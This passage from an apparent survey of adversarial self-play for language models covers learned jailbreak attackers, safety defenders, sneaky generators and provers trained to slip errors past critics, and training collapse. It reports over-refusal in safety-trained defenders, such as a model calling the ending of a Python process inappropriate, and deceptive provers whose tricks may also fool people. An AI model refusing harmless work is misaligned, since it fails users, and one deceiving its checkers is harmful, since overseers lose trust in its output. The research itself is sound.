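| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

AdvGame was the safest, and AdvGRPO refused the fewest harmless questions. The Self-RedTeam row may be unreliable. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the figures for other methods from the AdvGame paper, but Liu and colleagues reported different results for their own 7B model, which had an attack success rate of 22.2% on DAN and answered 96.0% of XSTest. The versions or the test procedures must have differed, so the ranking is uncertain.

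The defender trained against the stronger attacker was safer, but it answered only 88.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 95.6% for the defender trained against the 7B attacker. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from refusing more often. Each row also comes from a single run.

In a separate ablation, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each version with three random seeds. Without the attacker's first stage, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, but it varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 17 points) that the size of the effect is unclear. Alternating after every step instead of every ten made little difference on WildJailbreak.

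AdvGRPO can also train attackers to hold a conversation, adapting each message to the defender's last reply. With up to five turns, the 14B version succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench requests, compared with 79.5% for the single-turn version. But these attackers trained only against a frozen GPT-4.1, and all the reported defenders trained on single-message attacks. The results therefore don't show whether training both sides over several turns would produce a defender that can resist multi-turn attacks.

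Tests on attacks unlike those in training exposed a weakness in the defenders. About a quarter of the attacks in DAN, which humans wrote in a different style, still succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the cause is the attacker's lack of variety, because it nearly always relied on fictional framing. Rewarding it for less predictable wording made its attacks slightly more diverse, but they still shared the same basic idea, and their success rate fell from 84% to 73%. However, that experiment used a frozen defender, and Liu's attackers also converged on one tactic when the defender was frozen. The experiment therefore doesn't show how diverse the attacks would be if the defender learned too.

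### Adversarial Self-Distillation: learning to turn back

A model can be unsafe even if it almost always begins with a refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) distinguishes the ability to start a safe response from the ability to recover after an unsafe start. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. It refuses 100% of the time if it always recovers from a compliant opening and 99% of the time if it never does, so an ordinary test would barely detect the difference. But an attack that makes the compliant opening likely would succeed almost every time against a model that never recovers.

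Training a model to repeat a standard refusal teaches it what to write after each word of that refusal. It doesn't directly teach the model what to do after an opening such as "Sure, here is". Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) gives feedback on whatever the model actually writes:

1. Existing attack programs search for disguised versions of harmful requests that succeed against the current model.
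2. The learner responds to a disguised request. Only responses that a judge considers harmful count towards this part of the training.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the original request without the disguise, followed by the learner's response so far. At each position, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's.

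After each cycle, the updated learner becomes the next teacher. The "self" in the name refers to the teacher. The challenger is a set of search programs, much as in image classification.

The loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the learner's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$. Suppose the learner has begun to comply and gives a probability of 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to turning back, while the teacher gives 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 1.15. If the learner moves to 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to 0.22.

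Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved that the learner's chance of recovering from a given opening differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the expected sum of these losses over the rest of the response. If the teacher recovers 80% of the time and $K$ is 0.02, the learner recovers at least 70% of the time. If $K$ is 2, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The result also depends on a reliable teacher. For Llama, the researchers used an added instruction to tell the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

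They compared ASD with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a wider range of harmful requests but trains on fixed responses. The first column of results shows how many of 100 harmful requests at least one attack got through:

| Model and training | Requests with a successful attack | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| With DAT | 44 | 50.0% | 77.3% |
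| With ASD | 14 | 31.2% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| With DAT | 47 | 42.4% | 63.1% |
| With ASD | 8 | 44.0% | 63.3% |

ASD was much safer than DAT on both models, but the cost was severe. The Qwen model refused more than two thirds of XSTest's harmless questions, although its MMLU score hardly changed. It had particular trouble with words that have a violent meaning and an ordinary one, refusing 68% of such questions compared with 8% before training. In one case, it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. (Liu and colleagues' test gave the same untrained Qwen model 95.6% on XSTest, so these percentages are comparable only within a study.)

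A second part of the loss keeps the learner close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. Without it, refusals would have been even more common. After one cycle, Llama answered 75.6% of XSTest when the loss included this part, and answered none of it when the part was removed.

The main test used new harmful requests but the same families of attack as in training, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. In one further test that went beyond the training attacks, Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced each model to begin with the first few tokens of a compliant answer and let it continue. On Qwen, ASD refused more often than DAT after every opening they tried, while DAT often stopped abruptly or repeated itself. On Llama, the result was reversed. After eight forced tokens, ASD explicitly refused only 6% of the time and DAT 16%, and both complied about 9% of the time. The evidence that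 ASD teaches a model to refuse after it has begun to comply therefore comes from one of the two models, with a single training run on each.

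## Training critics on errors made to deceive them

Unlike a defender in safety training, which has to write a good response, a critic only has to recognise a bad one, so it can be useful even on problems it couldn't solve. J-Zero trained a judge alongside its other roles, but none of those roles was trained to deceive it. In the systems covered in this section, the challenger earns its reward by getting a mistake past the critic.

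### One solution through the loop

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a "self-play critic" for mathematical reasoning. (This is not the Chen of *Self-Questioning Language Models*.) They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained one as a "sneaky generator", which rewrites a correct reasoning step to contain a subtle error. They trained the other as the critic, which reads the problem, the solution so far and the latest step, then writes a short critique ending in "correct" or "incorrect".

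Their printed example asks for the binary number 1011001 in base 4:

1. A third model, the solver, writes a solution. It groups the binary digits into pairs from the right (01, 01, 10, 01), converts each pair to one base-4 digit, and combines the digits into 1121.
2. The system picks a step at random, in this case the last one. The sneaky generator chooses from five types of error, settles on a calculation error, and changes the result to 11121.
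3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as a real error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
4. The critic reads the altered step. Here it notices the extra 1 and answers "incorrect", so it earns +1 and the sneaky generator −1. If it had accepted the step, the rewards would have been the other way round.

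The two results look alike on the page, but 1121 in base 4 is 89 and 11121 is 345.

The third stage is the validity constraint, which keeps harmless alterations from reaching the critic and gives the sneaky generator a negative reward for them. Without it, the generator could win by merely rewording a correct step, leaving the critic no error to find. When Chen and colleagues left harmless alterations out of the generator's training, only 12% of its alterations derailed the solver, compared with 25% when they included them.

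However, the test measures how a step affects the solver's success, not whether the step is true. It could count a true statement as an error if it sends the solver down a dead end, and it would throw out a false statement that the solver later notices and repairs. The result also depends on chance, since a solver that would recover from an altered step 30% of the time would still fail all four attempts 24% of the time.

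### How both models learn

Both models learn from stored games. The update resembles GRPO. It computes the advantage as the reward minus the average reward and penalizes moving too far from the starting model.

The sneaky generator's training data contains equal numbers of alterations that did no damage, damaging alterations that the critic caught, and damaging alterations that fooled the critic. Their rewards are −1, −1 and +1, which average −1/3. Before the penalty, a successful deception therefore has an advantage of +4/3, and each kind of failure has an advantage of −2/3.

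The critic's data is split evenly between right and wrong verdicts, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The critic judges each altered step four times, and its right and wrong verdicts on the same step form pairs. Using these pairs raised accuracy after the first round from 75.0% to 76.8% on ProcessBench, a test of error detection.

Some of the steps the critic judges must be correct. If every step contained an error, the critic could win every game by always answering "incorrect", just as a safety-trained model could win by refusing everything. Models without this training often answer "incorrect" too readily. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a critic, caught 85% of the wrong steps in one test but also rejected 81% of the correct ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of step was 52%, and random guessing would score 50%.

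Before the game began, both models trained on material derived from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 reasoning steps that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. The appendix to *SPC* reports 13,000 examples of turning a correct step into a wrong one, written with help from GPT-4, and 21,800 critiques that agreed with the human labels. The paper's claim to eliminate manual annotation therefore applies only to the game.

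### Error detection

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of steps with human labels. Each set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score about 50%:

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.1% | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
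| SPC before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| SPC after one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

The game helped on all three tests. On ProcessBench, 6.0 of the 6.9 points gained came from the first round, which used errors from a sneaky generator that had not yet learned from any game. Most of that improvement therefore came from practice on planted errors, without a challenger trained to find the critic's weaknesses. The second round added 3.0 of the 4.8 points gained on PRM800K, but it also roughly doubled the training data, which may explain some of that gain.

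On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, the critic improved only because it raised fewer false alarms. After the game, it accepted 68% of correct steps, up from 46%, but caught only 53% of errors, down from 64%.

The critic also became too strong for its opponent. After one round, the new sneaky generator fooled the new critic with only 13% of its valid errors. Training on games between these two lowered ProcessBench accuracy to 72.0%, possibly because of overfitting. Chen and colleagues instead matched the new generator against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. They then retrained the original models on the games from both rounds and reached 77.7% accuracy.

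### Guiding another model

A critic can also help a solver while it works. The solver writes one step at a time, and if the critic rejects a step, the solver tries again, up to five times. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each majority vote is among five answers:

| Solver | Alone | With critic | Majority vote | Critic and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
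| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% |

The critic helped about as much as majority voting, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The critic helped even the 32-billion-parameter solver, which is more than four times its size. This supports the idea that a model can recognise mistakes in work it couldn't do as well itself.

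The advantage over existing methods is smaller. Majority voting combined with an existing process reward model, which scores individual steps, reached 60.4%, 84.6% and 91.8% on the three solvers, so the self-play critic leads by between 3 and 12 problems out of 500. On the 2024 AIME competition, adding the critic to majority voting raised the Qwen solver's score from 5 to 7 problems out of 30, but two extra problems are weak evidence of an improvement. Without voting, the critic lowered the DeepSeek model's AIME score from 53.8% to 52.6%.

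### Prover-verifier games

SPC builds on an earlier game with a different purpose, which was to train a model to write solutions that are easy to check (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). The game used school mathematics problems with known answers, so a program could determine whether each solution was correct.

One language model, the prover, plays a helpful or a sneaky role depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that do. In each round, a fresh verifier first trains on a replay buffer of solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, and then a fresh prover trains against that verifier.

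The verifiers became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, the provers needed more and more training steps to succeed. However, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation made the game unstable, and one the same size as the prover never became more robust. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. But SPC's critic did improve against an opponent of its own size, so equal size doesn't always prevent improvement.

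### Can people check the solutions?

In the main human study, 75 people made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the prover-verifier game, people's speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

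The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% when it trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, which would mean that tricks learned against a small model also work on humans. The evidence is weak, since it comes from a pilot study of ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month. They acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and fatigue alone could explain a decline.

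*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tried an earlier suggestion that one model could find the answer and another could explain it. The solver is trained only for correctness, and a "translator" then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong, while a "sneaky" translator argues for an incorrect answer.

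The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy on 1,024 test problems was almost unchanged, at 56.9% compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, but its prover could not reason before writing its solution, which they say may be another main cause of the low score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so it is unclear whether the method avoids the tax or just produces text that a small verifier scores highly.

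### Real or correct?

In these games, the helpful prover's solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky prover's mostly incorrect. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the solution itself. Kirchner and colleagues used a very small classifier to test how easily the provers could be told apart. It distinguished them almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. Under a different reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier's robustness did not improve consistently.

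Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, make the source of the text the label on purpose, as in a generative adversarial network. Their system, SGALM, uses one language model in both roles. As the generator, it sees four examples from a dataset and writes a new one, including both the question and the answer. As the discriminator, it reads an example and says whether it is "Real" (human-written) or "Fake" (generated). The score is

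$$D = \frac{p(\text{Real})}{p(\text{Real}) + p(\text{Fake})}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The real-or-fake label doesn't record whether an answer is right. For an ideal discriminator, the score of an example $z$ would be

$$D(z) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(z)}{p_{\text{data}}(z) + p_{\text{model}}(z)}$$

where the two probabilities are how often $z$ occurs in the dataset and in the model's output. Suppose a correct solution is nine times as common in the model's output as in the dataset. Its score is 0.1. An incorrect solution that is equally common in both scores 0.5, so the generator, which trains to score highly, would learn to prefer it.

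Wu and colleagues give examples of the difference. After training, the discriminator gave a score of 0.0019 to a correct, human-written solution about the price of a painting and 0.91 to a correct, generated solution about rows of tulips. The two labels sometimes agree, as in the generated example with the lowest score, which contained nonsensical algebra.

SGALM still improved accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

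| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 48.0% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.6% |
| SGALM, discriminator updates only | 69.8% | 49.2% | 73.2% |
| SGALM | 72.7% | 53.0% | 75.1% |

Each score has an uncertainty of between 1 and 2 points, so only the lead over fine-tuning on GSM8K is reasonably clear.

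Real-or-fake labels can train a model to match the content and style of a dataset. They need no answer checker, so they suit tasks such as creative writing, where no program can decide what is correct. But they also train the model to copy the dataset's mistakes, and they penalise good answers that are unlike anything people wrote. They would become uninformative if the generator ever matched the data perfectly. Correct-or-incorrect labels stay informative as long as the model makes mistakes, but they require some way to establish what is correct.

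### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A critic trained on planted errors is useful only if it also catches the errors models make unprompted. SPC's three tests measure this directly, because their errors come from models' ordinary attempts to solve problems. ProcessBench, for example, draws on solutions from 12 models. The critic's improvement during the game is therefore evidence that practice on planted errors transfers to natural ones, at least in mathematics.

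The critic's skill transfers unevenly to natural errors, though. After one round, the critic caught about 87% of the sneaky generator's valid errors and 86% of the natural errors in PRM800K, whose errors had also served as examples for the first planted ones, but only 49% of those in DeltaBench. The validity test may be part of the reason, because it keeps only errors from which the solver never recovers, while long solutions from reasoning models often include mistakes that the model later corrects.

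*World Models in Words* (2026) compares planted and natural errors more directly. A vision-language model trained on planted errors about physical changes had to choose between a valid and an invalid explanation. It was right 79% of the time when the invalid one contained a planted error of a kind not used in training, and 71% when it contained a natural error. Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over chance when the errors were natural. Natural errors were harder partly because they were more ambiguous and often extended over several steps.

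Planted errors can also occur in unnatural proportions. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) adjusted the mix of errors among 20,000 training examples so that a few frequent types would not dominate. This helps a critic learn rare errors, but it may also lead it to expect them too often.

Training on planted errors may fail even when they closely resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared about 100,000 planted errors in multiplication with the errors in 100 of the model's own solutions. The planted errors included nearly all the types that the model made naturally. For Qwen2.5, in 70% of the solutions, the program that planted errors had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact error the model had made. Yet the training failed to teach models to correct themselves. Correcting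 one's own work is a different task from judging someone else's, and it may be harder because a model tends to find its own mistakes plausible. A separate critic may avoid some of that difficulty, but SPC's critic and sneaky generator started as copies of the same model, so they may share some blind spots.

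## How the designs compare, and when the training fails

SPC's challenger may rewrite only one step of a solution, while the challenger in Language Self-Play may write almost any query. The more freedom a challenger has, the more the system needs other ways to keep the challenges sound. The table compares twelve systems, and a dash in the last column means no known replay. "Self-questioning" is the system from *Self-Questioning Language Models*.

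| System | What the challenger may change | What keeps the challenge valid | Source of the correct answer | What earns the challenger a reward | Parts trained | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Pixel values | Perturbation budget | Original label | Nothing (a fixed search raises the loss) | Classifier | – |
| PAIRED | Layout of a maze | An unsolvable maze earns nothing | The environment's score | Estimated regret | Challenger, learner, antagonist | – |
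| UniGame | Visual tokens | Budget and CLIP filter | Dataset | The learner's loss | Perturber, understanding branch | Up to 50 pictures |
| MATE | Description or image of a source | Frozen reward model | The same reward model | Nothing (the hardest candidate is selected) | Both branches | Hard outputs become new sources |
| eva | Text of a prompt | Rewriting instructions | Reward model | Nothing (large reward gaps are selected) | Learner | One version, each prompt once |
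| Language Self-Play | Any query | Instructions, drift penalty, quality score | Reward model | Low learner reward, plus quality | One network, both roles | – |
| Self-questioning | Any question on a topic | Instructions | Majority vote or unit tests | Mixed results | One network, both roles | – |
| R-Zero | Any mathematics problem | Filter on agreement | Majority vote | Agreement near 50% | Two networks | – |
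| SAGE | Any coding or mathematics problem | The challenger must solve it | Python or an external judge | Being right when the opponent is wrong | Both roles | – |
| GAR | Combination of two existing problems | Lean compiler | Lean proof checker | A low pass rate above zero | Two networks | – |
| Self-RedTeam | Wording of a request | Judge's label must match the seed's | Safety classifier | The defender's mistakes, plus faithfulness | One network, both roles | – |
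| SPC | One step of a solution | The solver must fail after the change | The same test | Deceiving the critic | Two networks | Stored games |

### Minimax, regret and selection

Adversarial training of image classifiers and the zero-sum version of Language Self-Play both have true minimax objectives, although PGD only approximates the inner maximisation for image classifiers. Self-RedTeam and SPC come close because the two roles get opposite rewards when they compete, but both systems add other terms to discourage the challenger from gaming its reward. UniGame states a minimax objective but departs from it by training the learner only on challenges that pass a filter.

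PAIRED uses regret, which eva replaces with the gap between the learner's best and worst answers. R-Zero and the self-questioning system reward uncertainty, which they measure by how much the learner's answers disagree. GAR and SAGE reward the learner's failures, but only on problems solved at least once, by the learner itself in GAR and by the challenger in SAGE.

MATE and eva only alternate generation with selection, and neither trains a challenger to find weaknesses.

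### Valid, correctly labelled and learnable

A challenge is valid if it has a correct answer, correctly labelled if training rewards that answer, and learnable if practising it improves the model. Each requirement can fail on its own. A problem with contradictory conditions isn't valid. "What is 15% of 80?" is valid, but if the stored answer is 15, it is mislabelled and training on it would teach the model a mistake. An olympiad problem can be valid and correctly labelled but not learnable for a small model that fails every attempt.

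A generated example should be valid, have the correct label, and be something the learner can learn from, but most checks cover only some of these requirements. A pixel budget protects an image's validity and label, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can learn from the image. GAR uses Lean to guarantee that a proof is correct, but it needs the pass rate to judge difficulty. R-Zero uses agreement among the learner's answers to check all three requirements, so a misleading level of agreement can let through a problem that fails any of them.

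In the coding version of Chen and colleagues' self-questioning system, a bad label can look like useful difficulty. The challenger writes a programming problem with five unit tests and gets a reward if the learner's program passes some tests but not all. If one test has the wrong expected output, even a perfect program passes only four of the five, so the challenger keeps getting the full reward however good the learner becomes.

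Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, checked R-Zero's problems for each kind of failure. They ran the method independently for five iterations instead of three, and used the challenger's own answer as the label instead of a majority vote. In the last iteration, each challenger wrote about 8,000 problems, and GPT-4.1-mini judged those in the target range of difficulty:

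| Problems after five iterations | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| In the target range of difficulty | 946 | 510 |
| Also well-posed | 850 | 465 |
| Also with a correct answer | 275 | 163 |

About 90% of the problems in the target range made sense, but only about 30% had the right answer. GPT-4.1-mini makes mistakes too, so the true share of right answers may be higher, but wrong answers were still much more common than meaningless questions. Only about 2% of all the problems the 8B challenger wrote were in the target range, made sense and had the right answer.

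Invalid problems harm training even when they are a minority. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found ambiguous definitions, missing conditions and contradictory assumptions in R-Zero's problems. Repairing the flawed problems improved the learner with the same training settings. The paper's system, R-Quest, trains the learner to recognise and reject invalid questions.

### What happens without a validity filter

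*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest controlled study of collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The researchers switched this filter on and off while varying the rewards. The learner earned a reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers. The challenger earned more when the learner did badly, judged against either the true output or the output the challenger had claimed.

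They repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program gives exactly one integer. The last two columns show the learner's final accuracy:

| Filter | Challenger's reward uses | Learner's reward uses | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
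| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter, the learner improved even when its reward never referred to the true output. Without it, every Python run collapsed.

Training collapsed in two ways. A learner rewarded when its answers agree can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. A learner rewarded for predicting a program's true output can't do this, but its challenger began to write programs whose output varies, for example with the order in which Python stores a set. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, and the learner can't predict which.

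Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results with the invented language support a narrower conclusion. Programs in that language can't be ambiguous, and learners with true-output rewards stayed near their starting accuracy there without a filter. These learners needed problems with definite answers, whether from a filter or from the language itself. The study also tested only two kinds of learner reward and reports no repeated runs.

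Running a program is an unusually strict test. R-Zero has nothing comparable for problems written in English, and UniGame's CLIP filter is far weaker. Pu and colleagues therefore also tested a leaky filter, which admitted a share of the programs that failed the check. Both rewards in these runs did without the true output:

| Failing programs admitted | 0% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
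| Accuracy on output prediction | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 0.4% |

The damage began before it became visible. At 5%, the gap between how often the learner's answers agreed with each other and how often they were right had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 on the training problems. At 40%, accuracy on the task had collapsed, but the average over a wider mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the failure.

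In the sweep, a 5% leak from the start of training lowered accuracy by less than a point. But when the researchers trained with a perfect filter for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without the leak. Leaks may do more harm later in training, but two single runs could also differ this much by chance.

### Challenges that become too similar

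A challenger can also fail by writing the same problem repeatedly. In Dineen and colleagues' R-Zero runs, nearly all of the loss of variety happened between the first and second iterations, despite R-Zero's penalty for similar wording.

Differences in wording don't reliably show that problems are varied. A question about two trains and one about two pumps may share hardly any words and still need the same equation. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion" and identifies a second form, which occurs when a penalty compares problems only within one batch. The challenger can then alternate between a few types, each of which looks new when it returns. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) also reports that penalties on wording are insufficient, and proposes dividing the space of possible questions into regions by meaning and rewarding the challenger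 for covering them.

Dineen and colleagues tried a blunter remedy, removing a random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary in every batch, except for the tokens needed for formatting. The challenger can't settle on a fixed template if some of its words keep disappearing. Raising the randomness of its sampling instead didn't work, because the challenger could no longer produce enough valid problems to fill a batch.

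The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are existing methods for stopping a model's output from becoming too predictable:

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| R-Zero, 15% of vocabulary removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero, 25% of vocabulary removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| R-Zero with KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
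| R-Zero with Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |

In this rerun, R-Zero improved the 8B model by only half a point, whereas Huang and colleagues reported a gain of about five. The two studies used different labels and benchmarks, and Dineen and colleagues used the final iteration instead of the best one. The smaller model still gained about eight points.

Removing 25% of the vocabulary added 4.4 points for the 8B model but lowered the 4B model's score. About 70% of the 8B model's gain came from two small competition benchmarks, AMC and AIME 2025. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov also improved the 8B model by more than two points, although the questions hardly changed by four simple measures. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with how varied the questions are.

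A separate test gives better evidence that variety helps. Dineen and colleagues took the final problems from each 8B run, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The 4B model scored 30.1 before training, 38.2 after training on R-Zero's problems, and 41.3 after training on those from the reduced vocabulary. Most of the gain came from training on checked problems of either kind, and the more varied set added about three points.

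The remedy also adds errors. The 8B challenger produced twice as many correctly labelled problems in the target range (325 instead of 163), but the number with wrong answers tripled, from 347 to 1,083. Better answer checking could remove most of those errors while keeping the variety.

Human examples can also keep the challenger from narrowing. Yu and colleagues found that examples from one subject tended to help most on tests of that subject, so developers have some influence over what the model learns through the examples they choose. But a badly chosen set could narrow the training in a different way.

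### Forgetting

When the challenger shifts to new problems, the learner may lose skills it no longer practises, and an average score can hide the loss. In Dineen and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero, the 8B model gained about 5 points on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench but lost 5.0 on AMC and 4.5 on AIME 2025. The two losses may be partly noise, since the AMC score had a standard error of 7.7 points.

Collapse can spread well beyond the trained task. Pu and colleagues trained their Python models only to predict outputs. Without the filter, the models also lost the ability to infer an input from an output and to write code.

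A replay buffer helps only if the problems in it are sound. Pu and colleagues' system kept up to 16,384 old problems and mixed them into later batches, but this didn't prevent the runs without a filter from failing, because the buffer also stored the ambiguous programs. Replay also can't protect a skill that never appeared in the game. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment. It also cites Lin's study of reinforcement learning on code, in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, and early stopping recovered part of the loss.

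### When one side overpowers the other

Under GRPO, problems that are much too hard or much too easy for the learner provide little learning signal. If the learner has a 2% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts will fail about 85% of the time, and if it has a 98% chance, all eight will succeed just as often.

A stronger challenger doesn't necessarily help. When Dineen and colleagues paired a 4B learner with an 8B challenger, the learner scored 38.8, compared with 38.3 with a 4B challenger. The separate test had shown that the 8B model's problems could teach a 4B model, and the researchers attribute the result to poorly matched difficulty during live training. Reducing the stronger challenger's vocabulary lowered the score by 1.4 points.

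Training can also plateau, rather than collapse, when the learner outgrows the challenger. Even with a strict filter, Pu and colleagues' learner improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly on replayed problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. By the late stages, fewer than 1% of the challenger's proposals entered the training pool. Loosening the filter didn't help because too few of the proposed problems were at the right difficulty. They suggest adding problems from outside, but did not test this.

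Other systems try to restore the balance between the two sides directly. UniGame gives its small perturber a much higher learning rate, AdvGRPO trains its attacker first, and SPC matches a weak challenger against an earlier critic. These adjustments can keep the two sides competitive, but the model will still learn the wrong thing if the problems are bad.

### Blind spots that both roles share

When both roles come from the same model, they may agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose the challenger and learner each get 20% of problems wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. Even if they always give the same wrong answer when both fail, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no information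 to a single answer.

A blind spot shared by the challenger and the learner can also keep the challenger from generating the questions that would expose it, and training can make the blind spot larger. In Pu and colleagues' Python runs with agreement rewards and no filter, it took roughly 200 steps for the learner's answers to match each other almost always, though they were almost never correct. R-Zero's majority labels also lost accuracy faster when one network was both challenger and learner.

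Giving true outputs to the challenger alone doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In those Python runs, it made the collapse come sooner. Pu and colleagues explain that the challenger wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the learner to converge on one answer. In the invented language, however, the learner ended at 38% with such a challenger and at 18% with one that lacked true outputs, so the effect may not be general.

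Using separate networks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if both start as copies of the same model. An outside check is more dependable, even if it is narrow. Pu and colleagues' filter kept agreement and accuracy close together without identifying the right answers for the learner. Finding a blind spot also requires outside information, such as a sample of problems checked by people or by an unrelated model, because the scores inside the loop will look good despite it.

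### Comparisons that could credit the adversary

A model that improves during self-challenging may have benefited from more training, more varied data or a good reward model. Five comparisons would help to separate these causes from the adversarial element:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Systems that ran it | Systems that ran part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data with equal compute | Extra training | – | UniGame, eva, Language Self-Play, Self-RedTeam, self-questioning |
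| Random or uniform challenges | Variety alone | PAIRED, eva | UniGame, MATE |
| Frozen challenger | Practice on model-written problems | R-Zero, R-Few, self-questioning | SPC |
| Repeated training runs | Luck | Self-questioning | AdvGRPO, CompassPlay |
| Test by a new adversary | Overfitting to the training opponent | Image classifiers, Self-RedTeam, prover-verifier games | AdvGRPO, Adversarial Self-Distillation |

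Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet. Su and colleagues matched the number of training steps, but a step that decodes and re-encodes a picture takes more compute than an ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MATE needs more compute than other post-training methods because it proposes and scores candidates. Kuba and colleagues compared self-play with training on existing prompts, but self-play also used compute to generate the challenger's queries. A fair baseline would use the same total compute by generating extra answers or training for extra steps.

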